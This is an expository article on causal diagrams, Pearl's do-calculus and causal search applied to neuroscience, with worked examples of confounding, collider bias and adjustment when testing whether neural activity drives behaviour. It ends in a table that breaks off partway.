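# Causal diagrams and causal search: testing whether a neural variable drives behaviour

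## What it means for a neural variable to drive behaviour

Causal diagrams and causal search are two families of methods for working out what causes what from data, mainly where a clean experiment is hard to run. A causal diagram is a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. Given such a diagram and ordinary observations, one can use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods to determine whether the effect of intervening to change a variable can be calculated, and if so, how. Causal search starts from the observations and looks for the diagrams that could explain them. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, at Carnegie Mellon University, built much of it. Both are useful in neuroscience because much of neuroscience involves looking for brain activity that predicts what an animal or a person is about to do, and activity can predict behaviour without helping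 to cause it.

### Signals that predict behaviour

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Researchers record spikes with fine electrodes inside the brain, or take coarser measurements from outside it with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. From these recordings they compute a number for each trial, such as one cell's firing rate over half a second, the strength of a rhythm in some frequency band, or how closely the activity of a whole population matches a given pattern. Any such number is a neural variable, written X below. Behaviour, written R for response, is whatever the experimenter measures the subject doing, such as a choice between left and right or a reaction time. S is the stimulus. A decoding model predicts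 S or R from X, and an encoding model predicts X from S or R.

The recordings have become very large. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) maps activity in mice performing a visual decision task. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, which reuses the data, 12 laboratories contributed recordings targeting 279 brain areas in 139 mice. Even so, the recordings from any one mouse miss nearly all of its roughly 70 million neurons, as well as many other things that affect what it does next, such as how alert it is.

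The best-known predictive signal comes from MT, a visual area of the brain whose cells respond to motion. Britten and colleagues had monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and judge its main direction. Urai and Murphy (2016) recount in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities* that the firing of single MT neurons predicted the monkey's answer, even across repeats of an identical stimulus. The usual measure is choice probability, which is the probability that a neuron fired more on a trial that ended in the choice it favours than on a trial with the same stimulus that ended in the other choice. A value above one half, the chance level, means that the neuron's firing carries information about the decision that the stimulus alone does not supply, but it does not by itself show that the neuron helped to make the decision.

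### Cause as the result of setting a variable

Neuroscientists use causal words in several ways. Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, complain that the term "causality" refers to different concepts in the field and breeds confusion. Pearl and the Carnegie Mellon group share one fairly sharp meaning, which rests on intervention. X causes R if setting X from outside changes the distribution of R. In symbols, there must be two values x₁ and x₂ for which

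P(R | do(X = x₁)) ≠ P(R | do(X = x₂)).

The notation do(X = x) means forcing X to the value x, regardless of its usual causes. The ordinary conditional probability P(R | X = x) is instead the probability of R on trials where X took the value x without intervention.

Scheines, in *Computation and Causation*, gives nearly the same definition and illustrates it with tar-stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Handing out tar-dissolving soap would not save lives. The soap would remove the stains, but smoking would still cause cancer, and stains would no longer predict it among people who washed them off. A neural variable might likewise predict a choice only because the two share a cause.

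Scheines requires that an intervention fix the value of X completely and not affect R except through X. Currents and drugs applied to brain tissue rarely meet both requirements, so for most neural variables the definition describes an ideal experiment that no laboratory can run. A causal claim can still make sense without a feasible experiment. People accept that the moon causes the tides although nobody has moved the moon, and Scheines's explanation is that they can coherently imagine moving it. Scheines grants the philosophical objection that the definition is circular, since setting X means causing it to take a value. The definition does not reduce causation to anything simpler, but it specifies which experiment, real or imagined, a causal claim is about.

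The definition covers the whole distribution of R, so a variable that increases the spread of reaction times without changing their mean counts as a cause. It also sets no minimum effect size, so a neuron that changes one choice in a million is a cause of choice. A claim that X drives R therefore needs an effect size, such as how much the mean of R changes when X increases by one.

Many good questions can be answered without causal knowledge. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, compare two uses of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease. Early diagnosis requires only the probability of the disease given the scan. But to choose a form of brain stimulation that would slow the disease, one has to know how changing brain activity would affect it.

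### Chain, fork and collider

In a causal diagram, an arrow from X to R means that X is a direct cause of R, meaning that setting X changes R even when the other variables in the diagram are held fixed. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the diagram contains. If we add a variable that lies between X and R, the arrow may be replaced by two, one from X to the new variable and one from the new variable to R.

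Independence links causal diagrams to data. Two variables are independent when knowing one doesn't help you guess the other, and conditionally independent when this is true once a third variable is known. Most of what follows relies on three patterns, each with three variables.

In a chain, S → X → R, the contrast of a picture (S) changes a neuron's firing rate (X), which changes how fast the animal responds (R). Contrast and response speed are correlated across trials. Among trials with the same firing rate, though, contrast does not help predict speed, because it affects the response only through the neuron.

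In a fork, X ← H → R, alertness (H) raises the firing rate (X) and speeds up the response (R). Firing rate and response speed are correlated although neither affects the other, and the correlation disappears among trials on which the animal was equally alert.

A collider differs from the other structures because holding the common effect fixed makes its two independent causes dependent. In S → X ← H, contrast (S) and alertness (H) both raise the firing rate (X), and they are independent because the experimenter picks the contrast at random. But among trials with a high firing rate, if the picture was faint, the animal was probably alert, since the faint picture is unlikely to explain the high rate by itself.

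In both chains and forks, the outer variables are correlated and the correlation vanishes given the middle variable, so this pattern does not reveal which way the arrows run. In a collider, the outer variables are uncorrelated but become correlated given the middle variable. Search algorithms rely heavily on this difference to infer causal direction, and a rule called d-separation extends the three patterns to diagrams of any size.

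### Why a signal might predict behaviour

The starting point is the common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in his posthumous book *The Direction of Time* (1956). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states that if two events are positively correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause, and the correlation vanishes when that common cause is held fixed. If there are several common causes, all of them must be held fixed together. A correlation between a neural variable and a response therefore has three possible explanations, which can combine: the variable affects the response, the response affects the variable, or something else affects both. A fourth possible explanation is that the way researchers selected their data produced the correlation.

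The first is the one everybody hopes for, that X causes R. Random fluctuations in a sensory neuron travel onward and tip the decision.

Causation can also run in reverse, from R to X. Moving changes what an animal sees and feels, and the brain also keeps track of the animal's movements. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, predicted the activity of more than 50,000 mouse neurons from video of the animals during a decision task. Movement-related activity appears across much of the brain, including sensory regions. An effect can predict a variable better than a cause does. In a toy system from Weichwald and Peters, X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. X₁ has variance 1, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is 10Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ accounts for 50 per cent of the variance of Y and X₂ for 99.5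 per cent, but setting X₂ does not change Y. Ranking the two by decoding accuracy would therefore put the effect above the cause.

A common cause is harder to deal with, because often nobody has measured it. Macke and Nienborg, in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, list it among the arrangements that can make a sensory neuron correlate with choice, and note that the shared input may not be observable. The common cause could be attention, but it could also be a neighbouring neuron. A neuron can predict choices just because it is connected to a neighbour that influences them. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* includes a wiring diagram in which one cell receives the relevant signal and two others show signs of it only because they are connected to that cell.

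Selecting which data to keep can introduce collider bias. Many fMRI studies exclude people who moved too much in the scanner. Suppose that a person's brain connectivity and a condition such as attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) both affect how much that person moves. Keeping only the people who lay still then creates an association between connectivity and the condition, or distorts an existing one. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025), in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience*, looked at 11,236 children in a large American imaging study and found that those with lower scores on a checklist for ADHD symptoms tended to move less. A cut-off on movement therefore disproportionately removes children with more symptoms. This shows that the bias can arise, but its effect probably varies a lot from one result to another.

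Measuring X before the response happens rules out one of the four explanations, that R caused X. Weichwald and Peters explain that, under the usual assumptions, the remaining possibilities are that X causes R directly or indirectly, that the two share a cause, or both. Selection also remains possible, because an analyst can discard trials or people after the experiment is over.

Even that one exclusion is weaker than it looks, because the decision behind the button press may form much earlier than the press itself. If an animal decides halfway through a trial, the decision can feed back to its sensory areas and affect activity recorded there before the press. The decision is then a common cause of X and R. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron’s causal effect*, recorded from V2, an early visual area, and found that choices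 were associated with changes in gain, meaning how strongly a cell responds to a given input. Those changes did not fit models in which influence runs only from neuron to choice, and Nienborg and Cumming concluded that top-down processes resembling attention contribute to the choice-related signal. The direction of influence remains unsettled and may differ from one area to the next. In one monkey in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, the choice signal in V2 appeared early and stayed flat, which is consistent with an influence on the decision, while the timing in V1, the area that feeds V2, strongly suggested feedback.

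Some correlations need no causal explanation. In Elliott Sober's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London correlate because both have risen for centuries. The same can happen in neural recordings. An electrode can shift slowly over a session while the animal loses its thirst and its interest, and the two trends will correlate. Reichenbach's principle also applies only to distinct things. A neuron's firing rate correlates with the average rate of a group that includes it because its own rate is part of that average.

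### Two models that no decoder can tell apart

A small worked example shows how complete the ambiguity can be. On each trial an animal sees a picture and presses a button. Let S be the picture's contrast, H the animal's alertness, which nobody records, and N some noise private to one neuron. Each is a deviation from its own average, and the three are independent normal variables with variance 1. The neuron's firing rate is

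X = S + H + N.

The response R is the speed of the press, also measured as a deviation from its average. In Model A, R = 3H + noise of variance 1, so alertness speeds up the press and the neuron has no effect on it. In Model B, R = X + noise of variance 7, so the neuron affects the press directly, and alertness affects it only through the neuron. In both models, the added noise is independent of everything else.

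X has variance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in both models. In Model A, the variance of R is 9 + 1 = 10, and X and R covary only through H, which gives a covariance of 3. In Model B, the variance of R is 3 + 7 = 10, and the covariance equals the variance of X, which is also 3. In both models, the best decoder therefore has a slope of 3/3 = 1 and accounts for 3²/(3 × 10) = 0.3 of the variance of R. Since the variables are normal, these variances and covariances fix the joint distribution of X and R, so neither more trials nor a better decoder can distinguish the models.

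Setting X to 1 erases every arrow into X in the diagram and replaces the equation X = S + H + N with X = 1, leaving the other equations unchanged.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of R on trials where X happens to equal 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of R on those trials | 7 | 7 |
| Mean of R after do(X = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of R after do(X = 1) | 10 | 7 |

In Model A, a firing rate of 1 is a sign that the animal is somewhat alert. H averages one third on such trials, so the predicted speed is three times one third, or 1. If the rate is forced to 1, it no longer indicates how alert the animal is. In Model B, the predicted speed is the same whether a rate of 1 is observed or forced.

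Weichwald and Peters build a similar pair of models from three variables. Both models give any data set the same likelihood, so maximising likelihood cannot distinguish between them. The model that a fitting procedure returns may depend on where the optimiser started.

Recording more variables can help. Contrast (S) is unrelated to speed (R) in Model A, but the two have a covariance of 1 in Model B, so an experimenter who also records S can tell the models apart. But suppose contrast affects the response by a route that bypasses X, with R = S + 2H + noise of variance 5. This third model matches Model B on all the variances and covariances of S, X and R, yet setting X has no effect on R, as in Model A. To rule it out, one must either assume that no such route exists or measure H.

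### Where the two frameworks came from

The biologist Sewall Wright drew the first path diagrams in the 1920s, attaching arrows and coefficients to systems of linear equations. The arrows show the direction of causation, which the equations alone do not. R = X + noise can be rearranged into X = R − noise, but slowing an animal's hand (R) does not change the firing that came before (X). Later social scientists worked out which correlations a given path diagram entails. In the early 1980s, Glymour and his student Scheines were looking for a general account of that link in linear models. Pearl, meanwhile, was using directed graphs to help artificial reasoners handle uncertainty, and the Carnegie Mellon group came across his work around 1988. According to Scheines, d-separation was the general connection between causal structure and data that they had been looking for. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines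 published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993. Pearl's main statements followed in a 1995 article and his 2000 book *Causality*.

Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues recall in *Automated Search for Causal Relations* that Pearl at first rejected the causal interpretation of his graphs because he doubted that search could be reliable when unobserved confounders might explain the associations. He later accepted it, and they say they did "some nudging". His worry was fair, and it still applies to brain data.

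The two programmes overlap a good deal. The 1993 book also covers predicting the results of interventions, and Pearl, with Thomas Verma, devised one of the earliest search algorithms. But they differ in emphasis. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, states that the purpose is to test whether the assumptions in a diagram suffice for calculating an effect from non-experimental data, not to validate those assumptions. Most of them are expressed by the arrows that the investigator left out. This approach gives an effect of 0 for the diagram of Model A and 1 for the diagram of Model B, and the investigator is responsible for choosing the right diagram. The search programme tries to make part of that choice from the data. It cannot do so with only X and R, as the two models show. Scheines thinks statisticians wrongly concluded from this kind of failure that because causal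 order cannot be inferred from two variables, it cannot be inferred from twenty either. But each added variable brings new independences to test, and some sets of independences fit very few diagrams.

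## Working out a neural variable's effect from a causal diagram

To calculate an effect from a causal diagram, one has to know what the diagram implies about recorded data and how the diagram changes when someone sets a variable from outside. A structural causal model covers both by attaching an equation to each variable.

### One equation for each variable

Suppose an animal has to press a button when it detects a faint picture. S is the picture's contrast, X is the firing rate of a sensory area, M is the activity of a second area that receives input from the first, H is the animal's arousal, and R is its choice to press or hold back. Each variable gets one equation, whose inputs are its direct causes and a noise term standing for everything the investigator left out:

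S = N₁; H = N₂; X = f(S, H, N₃); M = g(X, N₄); R = k(M, H, N₅).

The diagram therefore has the arrows S → X → M → R, H → X and H → R. The functions may have any shape, and the five noise terms are independent of one another. If two noise terms shared a cause, that cause would have to go into the diagram as a hidden variable.

As in Models A and B, setting the firing rate X to x replaces only the equation for X. Contrast and arousal then no longer affect the firing rate, but the firing rate still affects M, and arousal still affects the choice.

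Diagrams of this kind contain no loops, but connected brain areas often influence each other. An analyst can represent this without a loop by giving each area a separate variable for each moment, so that early activity in one area affects later activity in the other. Pearl notes that the definition of an intervention also applies to diagrams with loops, though effects become harder to calculate.

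Investigators seldom know the functions, so they hope to work out the effect from the diagram and the recordings alone. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) calls an effect identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of the recorded variables also give the same effect.

### Which correlations a diagram allows

A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. d-separation is the rule for deciding whether a set of variables Z blocks a path. By Pearl's 1995 definition, Z blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

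- the path contains a variable that belongs to Z and is not a collider on that path;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects belongs to Z.

Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The two are then independent given Z in every model with that diagram. The animal's diagram gives these results:

| Variables | Given | Result | Reason |
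|---|---|---|---|
| S and H | nothing | independent | every path meets a collider, X or R |
| S and M | X | independent | X blocks the chain, and R is a collider on the other path |
| S and R | X | dependent | conditioning on X opens S → X ← H → R |
| S and R | X and H | independent | X blocks the chain, and H blocks the other path |
| X and R | M and H | independent | M blocks the chain, and H blocks the fork |

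Stimulus and choice are dependent given X, even though the stimulus affects the choice only through X. Among trials with the same firing rate, a faint picture suggests an aroused animal, and an aroused animal is readier to press, so contrast still helps predict the choice. Conditioning on M as well does not remove this dependence. An experimenter who records from both areas and finds that contrast still predicts the choice might wrongly conclude that a third area carries the rest of the signal.

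### Back-door adjustment

Some paths between X and R begin with an arrow pointing into X, such as X ← H → R. Pearl calls them back-door paths, and they produce correlation without any effect of X. A set Z satisfies the back-door criterion if no member of Z is an effect of X and Z blocks every back-door path from X to R. In that case

P(r | do(x)) = Σ_z P(r | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability P(r | x) and the back-door formula both average the terms P(r | x, z) over the values of z. The conditional probability weights each term by how common that z is on trials where X happened to equal x, while the back-door formula weights it by how common that z is across all trials.

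Suppose the animal is aroused on half the trials, and firing is high on 80 per cent of aroused trials and 20 per cent of drowsy ones. High firing raises the probability of a press from 70 to 80 per cent when the animal is aroused, and from 30 to 40 per cent when it is drowsy. Without adjustment, the animal presses on 72 per cent of high-firing trials and 38 per cent of low-firing trials, a gap of 34 points. The adjustment formula gives 60 and 50 per cent, and this gap of 10 points is the effect of the firing.

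This works only if both levels of firing occur in both states. If firing were never high in a drowsy animal, the recordings could not show how a drowsy animal behaves when firing is high. Bridgeford and colleagues call this requirement positivity and warn that ordinary regression can hide its failure, whereas a method that pairs similar cases reveals it because some cases have no match.

They apply back-door reasoning to the effect of the scanning site on measurements of brain connectivity. Age can influence both where a person is scanned and the connectivity itself. Among 11,757 American children at 21 sites, every characteristic they compared except sex differed between sites. Investigators need not measure every common cause, as long as the variables they adjust for block each back-door path. In one of their diagrams, an unmeasured biological marker affects connectivity only through brain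 anatomy, so adjusting for anatomy blocks that path. Unmeasured differences in education can still bias the estimate, because no recorded variable lies on that path. Whichever method investigators use, they cannot verify from the data that they have adjusted for enough variables.

### Front-door adjustment

If nobody has measured arousal, the effect of X may still be identifiable through M. Pearl's front-door criterion has three conditions:

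- every directed path from X to R runs through M;
- there is no open back-door path between X and M;
- X blocks every back-door path from M to R.

The animal's diagram satisfies all three, and the effect is

P(r | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(r | x′, m) P(x′).

The inner sum is the back-door formula for the effect of M on R. It adjusts for X to block the path M ← X ← H → R. The outer sum averages that effect over the values of M that X = x produces. Pearl illustrates this with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with a hidden gene that causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine. Measuring tar lets us identify the effect of smoking on cancer, provided that smoking causes cancer only through tar.

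With linear equations, the formula multiplies two slopes. As in Models A and B, let X = S + H + N, where the three terms are independent with variance 1, and let R be a graded response, such as the speed of the press. Suppose M = X + noise of variance 1, and R = 0.5M + 2H + noise. One unit of X then raises R by 0.5. Regressing R on X gives 1.17, because arousal, H, raises both X and R. Regressing M on X gives a slope of 1, and regressing R on M and X gives a coefficient of 0.5 for M. The product of these two slopes is 0.5, so the formula recovers the correct effect without measurements of H.

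If arousal affects the second area too, so that M = X + H + noise, setting X still changes R by 0.5 per unit, but the two regressions give 1.33 and 1.3, whose product is 1.73. Simply regressing R on X gives 1.33, so in this case the front-door formula makes the estimate worse.

Brain recordings are probably closer to this second case. *Estimating Causal Mediation Effects under Correlated Errors* (2014) uses fMRI to study a pathway from the presupplementary motor area to the primary motor cortex, and lists several things that could affect the measurements from both regions. Head movement disturbs both, spontaneous activity unrelated to the task contributes to both, and a third region, the inferior frontal gyrus, may influence both regions.

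The mediators must also carry all of the effect, but electrodes sample only some of the cells through which it might travel. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, remark that such an analysis would be perfectly good if the rest of the brain did not exist. Even the mediators that are recorded can be hard to identify from the recordings. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multi-dimensional and Indirectly Observed Mediators* (2023) proposes a method for brain signals that have many dimensions and reflect the true mediator only indirectly. Its demonstration uses real recordings from 26 mice, but the mediator and the outcome are both artificial, so it cannot show whether a real brain meets the assumptions.

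### The do-calculus

Both kinds of adjustment follow from the three general rules of Pearl's do-calculus. Each rule permits a change to a formula if X and W d-separate Z from R after certain arrows are removed from the diagram. X, Z and W can be any non-overlapping sets of variables, and W may be empty.

- **Rule 1** drops an observation: P(r | do(x), z, w) = P(r | do(x), w). Remove the arrows into X.
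- **Rule 2** exchanges an action for an observation: P(r | do(x), do(z), w) = P(r | do(x), z, w). Remove the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- **Rule 3** drops an action: P(r | do(x), do(z), w) = P(r | do(x), w). Remove the arrows into X, then the arrows into any member of Z that is not a direct or indirect cause of something in W.

The front-door formula can be derived in a few steps. Rule 2 turns P(m | do(x)) into P(m | x), because a collider at R blocks the only back-door path between X and M. The effect of M, P(r | do(m)), is the sum over x of P(r | x, do(m)) P(x | do(m)). Rule 3 reduces P(x | do(m)) to P(x), since setting an effect does not change its cause, and Rule 2 reduces P(r | x, do(m)) to P(r | x, m), since conditioning on X blocks the back-door path from M to R. X affects R only through M, so averaging P(r | do(m)) over P(m | x) gives P(r | do(x)).

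In 1995 Pearl left open whether the rules could derive every identifiable effect. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that they can. If an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the rules turns it into a formula containing only observational quantities. So if no sequence works, at least two models share the diagram and the distribution of the recorded variables but give different values for the effect, and no analysis of the same recordings can distinguish them. The investigator has to measure something else, intervene, or assume more.

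The completeness result applies to a given diagram and assumes nothing about the shapes of the functions. Assuming linear relations can make more effects identifiable, and many uses of instrumental variables rely on this. Identifiability also does not account for sampling error, so estimating an identifiable effect may still take far more trials than a laboratory can collect. Researchers continue to use the rules to prove new criteria, such as the broader front-door criterion in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026).

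### When the common cause stays hidden

No sequence of the rules works when X affects R directly and a hidden H affects both. Models A and B are two members of a whole family of such models:

R = bX + 3(1 − b)H + noise,

with X = S + H + N as before and a noise variance of 7 − 6(b − 1)². The effect of X is b, so b = 0 gives Model A and b = 1 gives Model B. The covariance of X and R is 3b + 3(1 − b), which equals 3 for every b. Leaving out the noise, the variance of R is 3b² + 9(1 − b)² + 6b(1 − b), or 3 + 6(b − 1)², and the noise brings the total to 10 every time. Since all the variables are normal, every member of the family gives X and R the same joint distribution.

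| b | Noise variance | Slope of R on X | Mean of R after do(X = 1) | Covariance of H and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

If b = 2, the neuron's effect is twice the slope a decoder finds, because arousal has an opposing effect on the response. Values of b down to about −0.08 also fit the data on X and R, so these data don't determine whether the neuron's effect is positive or negative.

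Measuring H recovers b. The covariance of H and R is 3 − 2b, which differs for every member of the family, and a regression of R on X and H gives X the coefficient b. An imprecise measurement of H is much less useful. Suppose the experimenter uses pupil size as a proxy for arousal, and pupil size equals H plus an error of variance 1. In Model A, adjusting for pupil size lowers the slope only from 1 to 0.6, although the true effect is 0.

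An experiment on some other variable may not help either. In an example from Weichwald and Peters, alcohol slows activity in three brain regions, one of which affects the other two. Those two remain correlated after adjusting for alcohol and the region that affects them. Either could be influencing the other, or an unrecorded variable could be influencing both. Randomising who drinks alcohol does not distinguish these possibilities, because the predicted effects of alcohol are the same under all of them.

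### The causal hierarchy theorem

The numbers in the family above are contrived, but the problem is general. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what X indicates about R, doing covers what happens to R if someone sets X, and imagining covers what would have happened on a particular trial if X had been different, given what did happen.

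The causal hierarchy theorem is that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer do not determine all the answers at the layer above. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every model there is another with the same observational distribution in which some intervention has a different effect.

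The direction of an effect can even differ between the two layers. In a made-up example from the same work, 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would. The drug appears to help because most of the patients who take it are naturally resistant to the disease.

Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that silencing a neuron does not change how often an animal goes left or right. The neuron may have no influence on the choice, or silencing it may reverse the choice on every trial, turning as many lefts into rights as rights into lefts. Both possibilities give the same frequencies with and without silencing, so the frequencies can't show whether the neuron affected the choice on any given trial. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with the example of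 a patient who took a treatment and died.

They add that the theorem still allows causal inference from observations when the data are combined with extra knowledge or assumptions. A causal diagram supplies such knowledge, since each missing arrow is a claim about what an intervention would leave unchanged. Search methods also rely on an extra assumption, such as faithfulness, meaning that the data show no independences beyond those the diagram implies. The theorem does rule out showing that X drives R from decoding accuracy alone.

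### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Putting every recorded variable into a regression to control for possible confounding can introduce new errors.

Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect. In the linear example with R = 0.5M + 2H + noise and M = X + noise, setting X changes R by 0.5 per unit, all of it through M. A regression that includes both M and H gives X a coefficient of 0, so an analyst who wants the total effect would wrongly conclude that the sensory area has none. Including M but not H gives X a coefficient of 0.67, all of it due to arousal. Pearl shows that many statisticians have been too strict in advising against ever using variables that X affects. Front-door adjustment needs such variables, but it uses them in two stages instead of simply holding them fixed.

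Adjusting for a collider can produce a spurious effect. Suppose a neuron's activity X and a response R are independent, each with variance 1, and a third area receives both sensory input and a copy of the movement command, so that its activity is X + R + noise of variance 1. Adding this area to a regression of R on X gives X a coefficient of −0.5, so the neuron appears to suppress a response it does not affect.

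Selecting trials by performance causes a similar bias, as excluding people who move in a scanner can. For example, an animal might ignore the picture and guess left or right, while a neuron fires strongly on 90 per cent of trials with a picture on the right and 10 per cent of trials with one on the left. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, the neuron's response doesn't predict the choice across all trials. But on correct trials the choice matches the picture, so a strong response goes with a rightward choice 90 per cent of the time. Correctness is a collider because it depends on both the picture and the choice. Comparing only trials with the same picture would block the path, but the animal always makes the same choice on correct trials with the same picture, so there are no differences in choice to compare.

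Holding the stimulus fixed can increase the bias from arousal. It is often sensible to do so, because the stimulus may affect the choice by routes that bypass X. But in Model A it raises the slope of R on X from 1 to 1.5, although the true effect is 0. Changes in contrast make X vary for reasons unrelated to arousal, so when contrast is fixed, arousal accounts for half of the variance of X instead of a third. Choice probability compares trials with the same stimulus, so arousal can distort it in the same way.

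### The objection that the diagram is only assumed

The right adjustment depends on the diagram, which the investigator must first obtain. Pearl conceded in 1995 that the basic limitation of his methods was their reliance on causal assumptions that observational studies usually cannot test. He replied that any causal conclusion from such studies relies on causal assumptions, and that a diagram makes them precise enough to debate or to check by experiment. *Causal Inference* (2025), a survey of three frameworks for the subject, also starts from the need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical analysis. An investigator who regresses choice on firing rate and interprets the slope as an effect has also assumed a diagram, in which nothing affects both variables.

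The reply is good, but it does not make the assumptions true. Pearl also shows that, without restrictions on the functions, adding an arrow between existing variables can make an effect impossible to identify but can never make one identifiable. A sceptic who keeps adding plausible arrows to a diagram of the brain will therefore soon make the effect impossible to calculate. For most recordings, it is probably right to conclude that the effect cannot be calculated, but the diagram at least shows which variables the next experiment should measure.

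Researchers can check some assumptions against the recordings. The two-area diagram implies that S and M are independent given X, which can be tested without measuring arousal. If arousal also affects M, as in the version that made the front-door estimate wrong, a regression of M on X and S gives S a coefficient of −0.5 instead of the 0 that the diagram implies. A coefficient clearly different from 0 therefore counts against the diagram, but it could also come from a direct route from S to M or a noisy measurement of X. A coefficient near 0 supports the diagram but does not prove it. If arousal affected M and S also had a direct effect of 0.5 on M, the two contributions to the coefficient would cancel, and the diagram would pass the test with both arrows missing.

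## What encoding and decoding results say about causes

Researchers test statistical independences whenever they fit an encoding or decoding model and ask which neural variables matter in it, though few set out to test whether a stimulus is independent of one brain area given another. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) used causal diagrams and d-separation to work out what the results of these tests imply about causes.

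### Relevance as a test of independence

In an encoding model, a neural variable is relevant if its distribution differs between experimental conditions. This is dependence between the variable and the condition, ignoring the other variables. In a decoding model, a variable is relevant if leaving it out makes the best possible decoder worse. This is dependence between the variable and the condition given all the other recorded variables. A common test is to shuffle the variable's values across trials and see whether decoding accuracy drops.

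Some analyses use a decoder but test only ordinary dependence. In a searchlight analysis, a researcher trains a classifier on a small cluster of voxels (the volume elements of an fMRI scan) and repeats this at every location in the brain. Each result shows only whether the cluster as a whole depends on the condition, so Weichwald and colleagues treat a searchlight as an encoding analysis.

The condition can be a stimulus S, which comes before the recorded activity, or a response R, which comes after it. Of the four combinations of model and condition, encoding models of a stimulus and decoding models of a response predict an effect from its cause. Of these two, only encoding models of a stimulus support causal conclusions, because an experimenter can randomise the stimulus but not the response.

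### When the condition is a stimulus

If the experimenter picks the stimulus at random, nothing in the brain can affect the stimulus or share a cause with it. So a neural variable is an effect of the stimulus if and only if it is relevant in encoding, meaning that it depends statistically on the stimulus.

A decoding model alone cannot show whether a stimulus affects a neural variable. In S → X₁ ← X₂, the contrast of a picture (S) and the animal's alertness, recorded as X₂, both raise the firing of a visual neuron (X₁). X₂ helps the decoder work out how much of the firing is due to the picture, so X₂ is relevant even though the picture does not affect it. In S → X₁ → X₂, the picture affects X₂ only through X₁. X₂ adds nothing once the decoder has X₁, so it is irrelevant even though it is an effect of the picture.

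Fitting both models to the same data gives more information than fitting either alone. If a variable is relevant in encoding but irrelevant in decoding, it must be an indirect effect of the stimulus, relative to the variables that the experimenter recorded. The effect can't be direct, because the decoding model conditions on the other variables, and conditioning on them never blocks a direct arrow.

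Relevance in both the encoding and decoding models does not show that an effect is direct. Suppose S → X₁ → X₂ and S → X₃ ← X₂. Conditioning on X₁ blocks the chain from S to X₂, but conditioning on the collider X₃ opens another path between them. X₂ therefore stays relevant in decoding, even though S affects it only through X₁.

A variable that is irrelevant in encoding but relevant in decoding, such as the alertness signal above, provides what Weichwald and colleagues call brain-state context. The stimulus does not affect this variable, but the variable helps in interpreting others that the stimulus does affect. It does not have to influence them, because a hidden common cause H, as in S → X₁ ← H → X₂, would give the same encoding and decoding results for the context variable X₂.

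### When the condition is a response

Activity recorded before a response may cause it or only share a cause with it, and relevance in encoding doesn't show which. In X₂ ← X₁ → R, both neural variables predict the response, but only X₁ causes it. A variable that is irrelevant in encoding is not a cause of the response.

Decoding results alone also don't show whether a variable affects the response. In X₂ → X₁ ← H → R, where H is hidden, neither recorded variable affects the response, but both help to predict it. X₁ carries information about H, and X₂ helps the decoder remove the part of X₁ unrelated to H. Decoding can also miss a cause. In X₂ → X₁ → R, X₂ is a cause of the response but doesn't improve the prediction once X₁ is known.

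A variable can pass both tests without being a cause, as in the fork X ← H → R with H hidden. X depends on R, and because nobody recorded H, conditioning on the other recorded variables may not block the path. Model A has this structure, with alertness as H. Recording more neurons does not necessarily help. Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging*, give an example in which H affects two neural variables as well as the response. Each variable is an imperfect indicator of H, so each improves the decoder, although neither affects behaviour. Even a thousand such neurons could all be relevant in both models without affecting behaviour.

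Encoding and decoding results together can still rule out some causal roles. A variable relevant only in encoding is not a direct cause of the response, though it may be an indirect cause or not a cause at all. A variable relevant only in decoding is not a cause of the response, but provides brain-state context. The full set of rules is as follows.

| Encoding model | Decoding model | Stimulus-based experiment | Response-based experiment |
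|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | not used | effect of S | inconclusive |
| irrelevant | not used | not an effect of S | not a cause of R |
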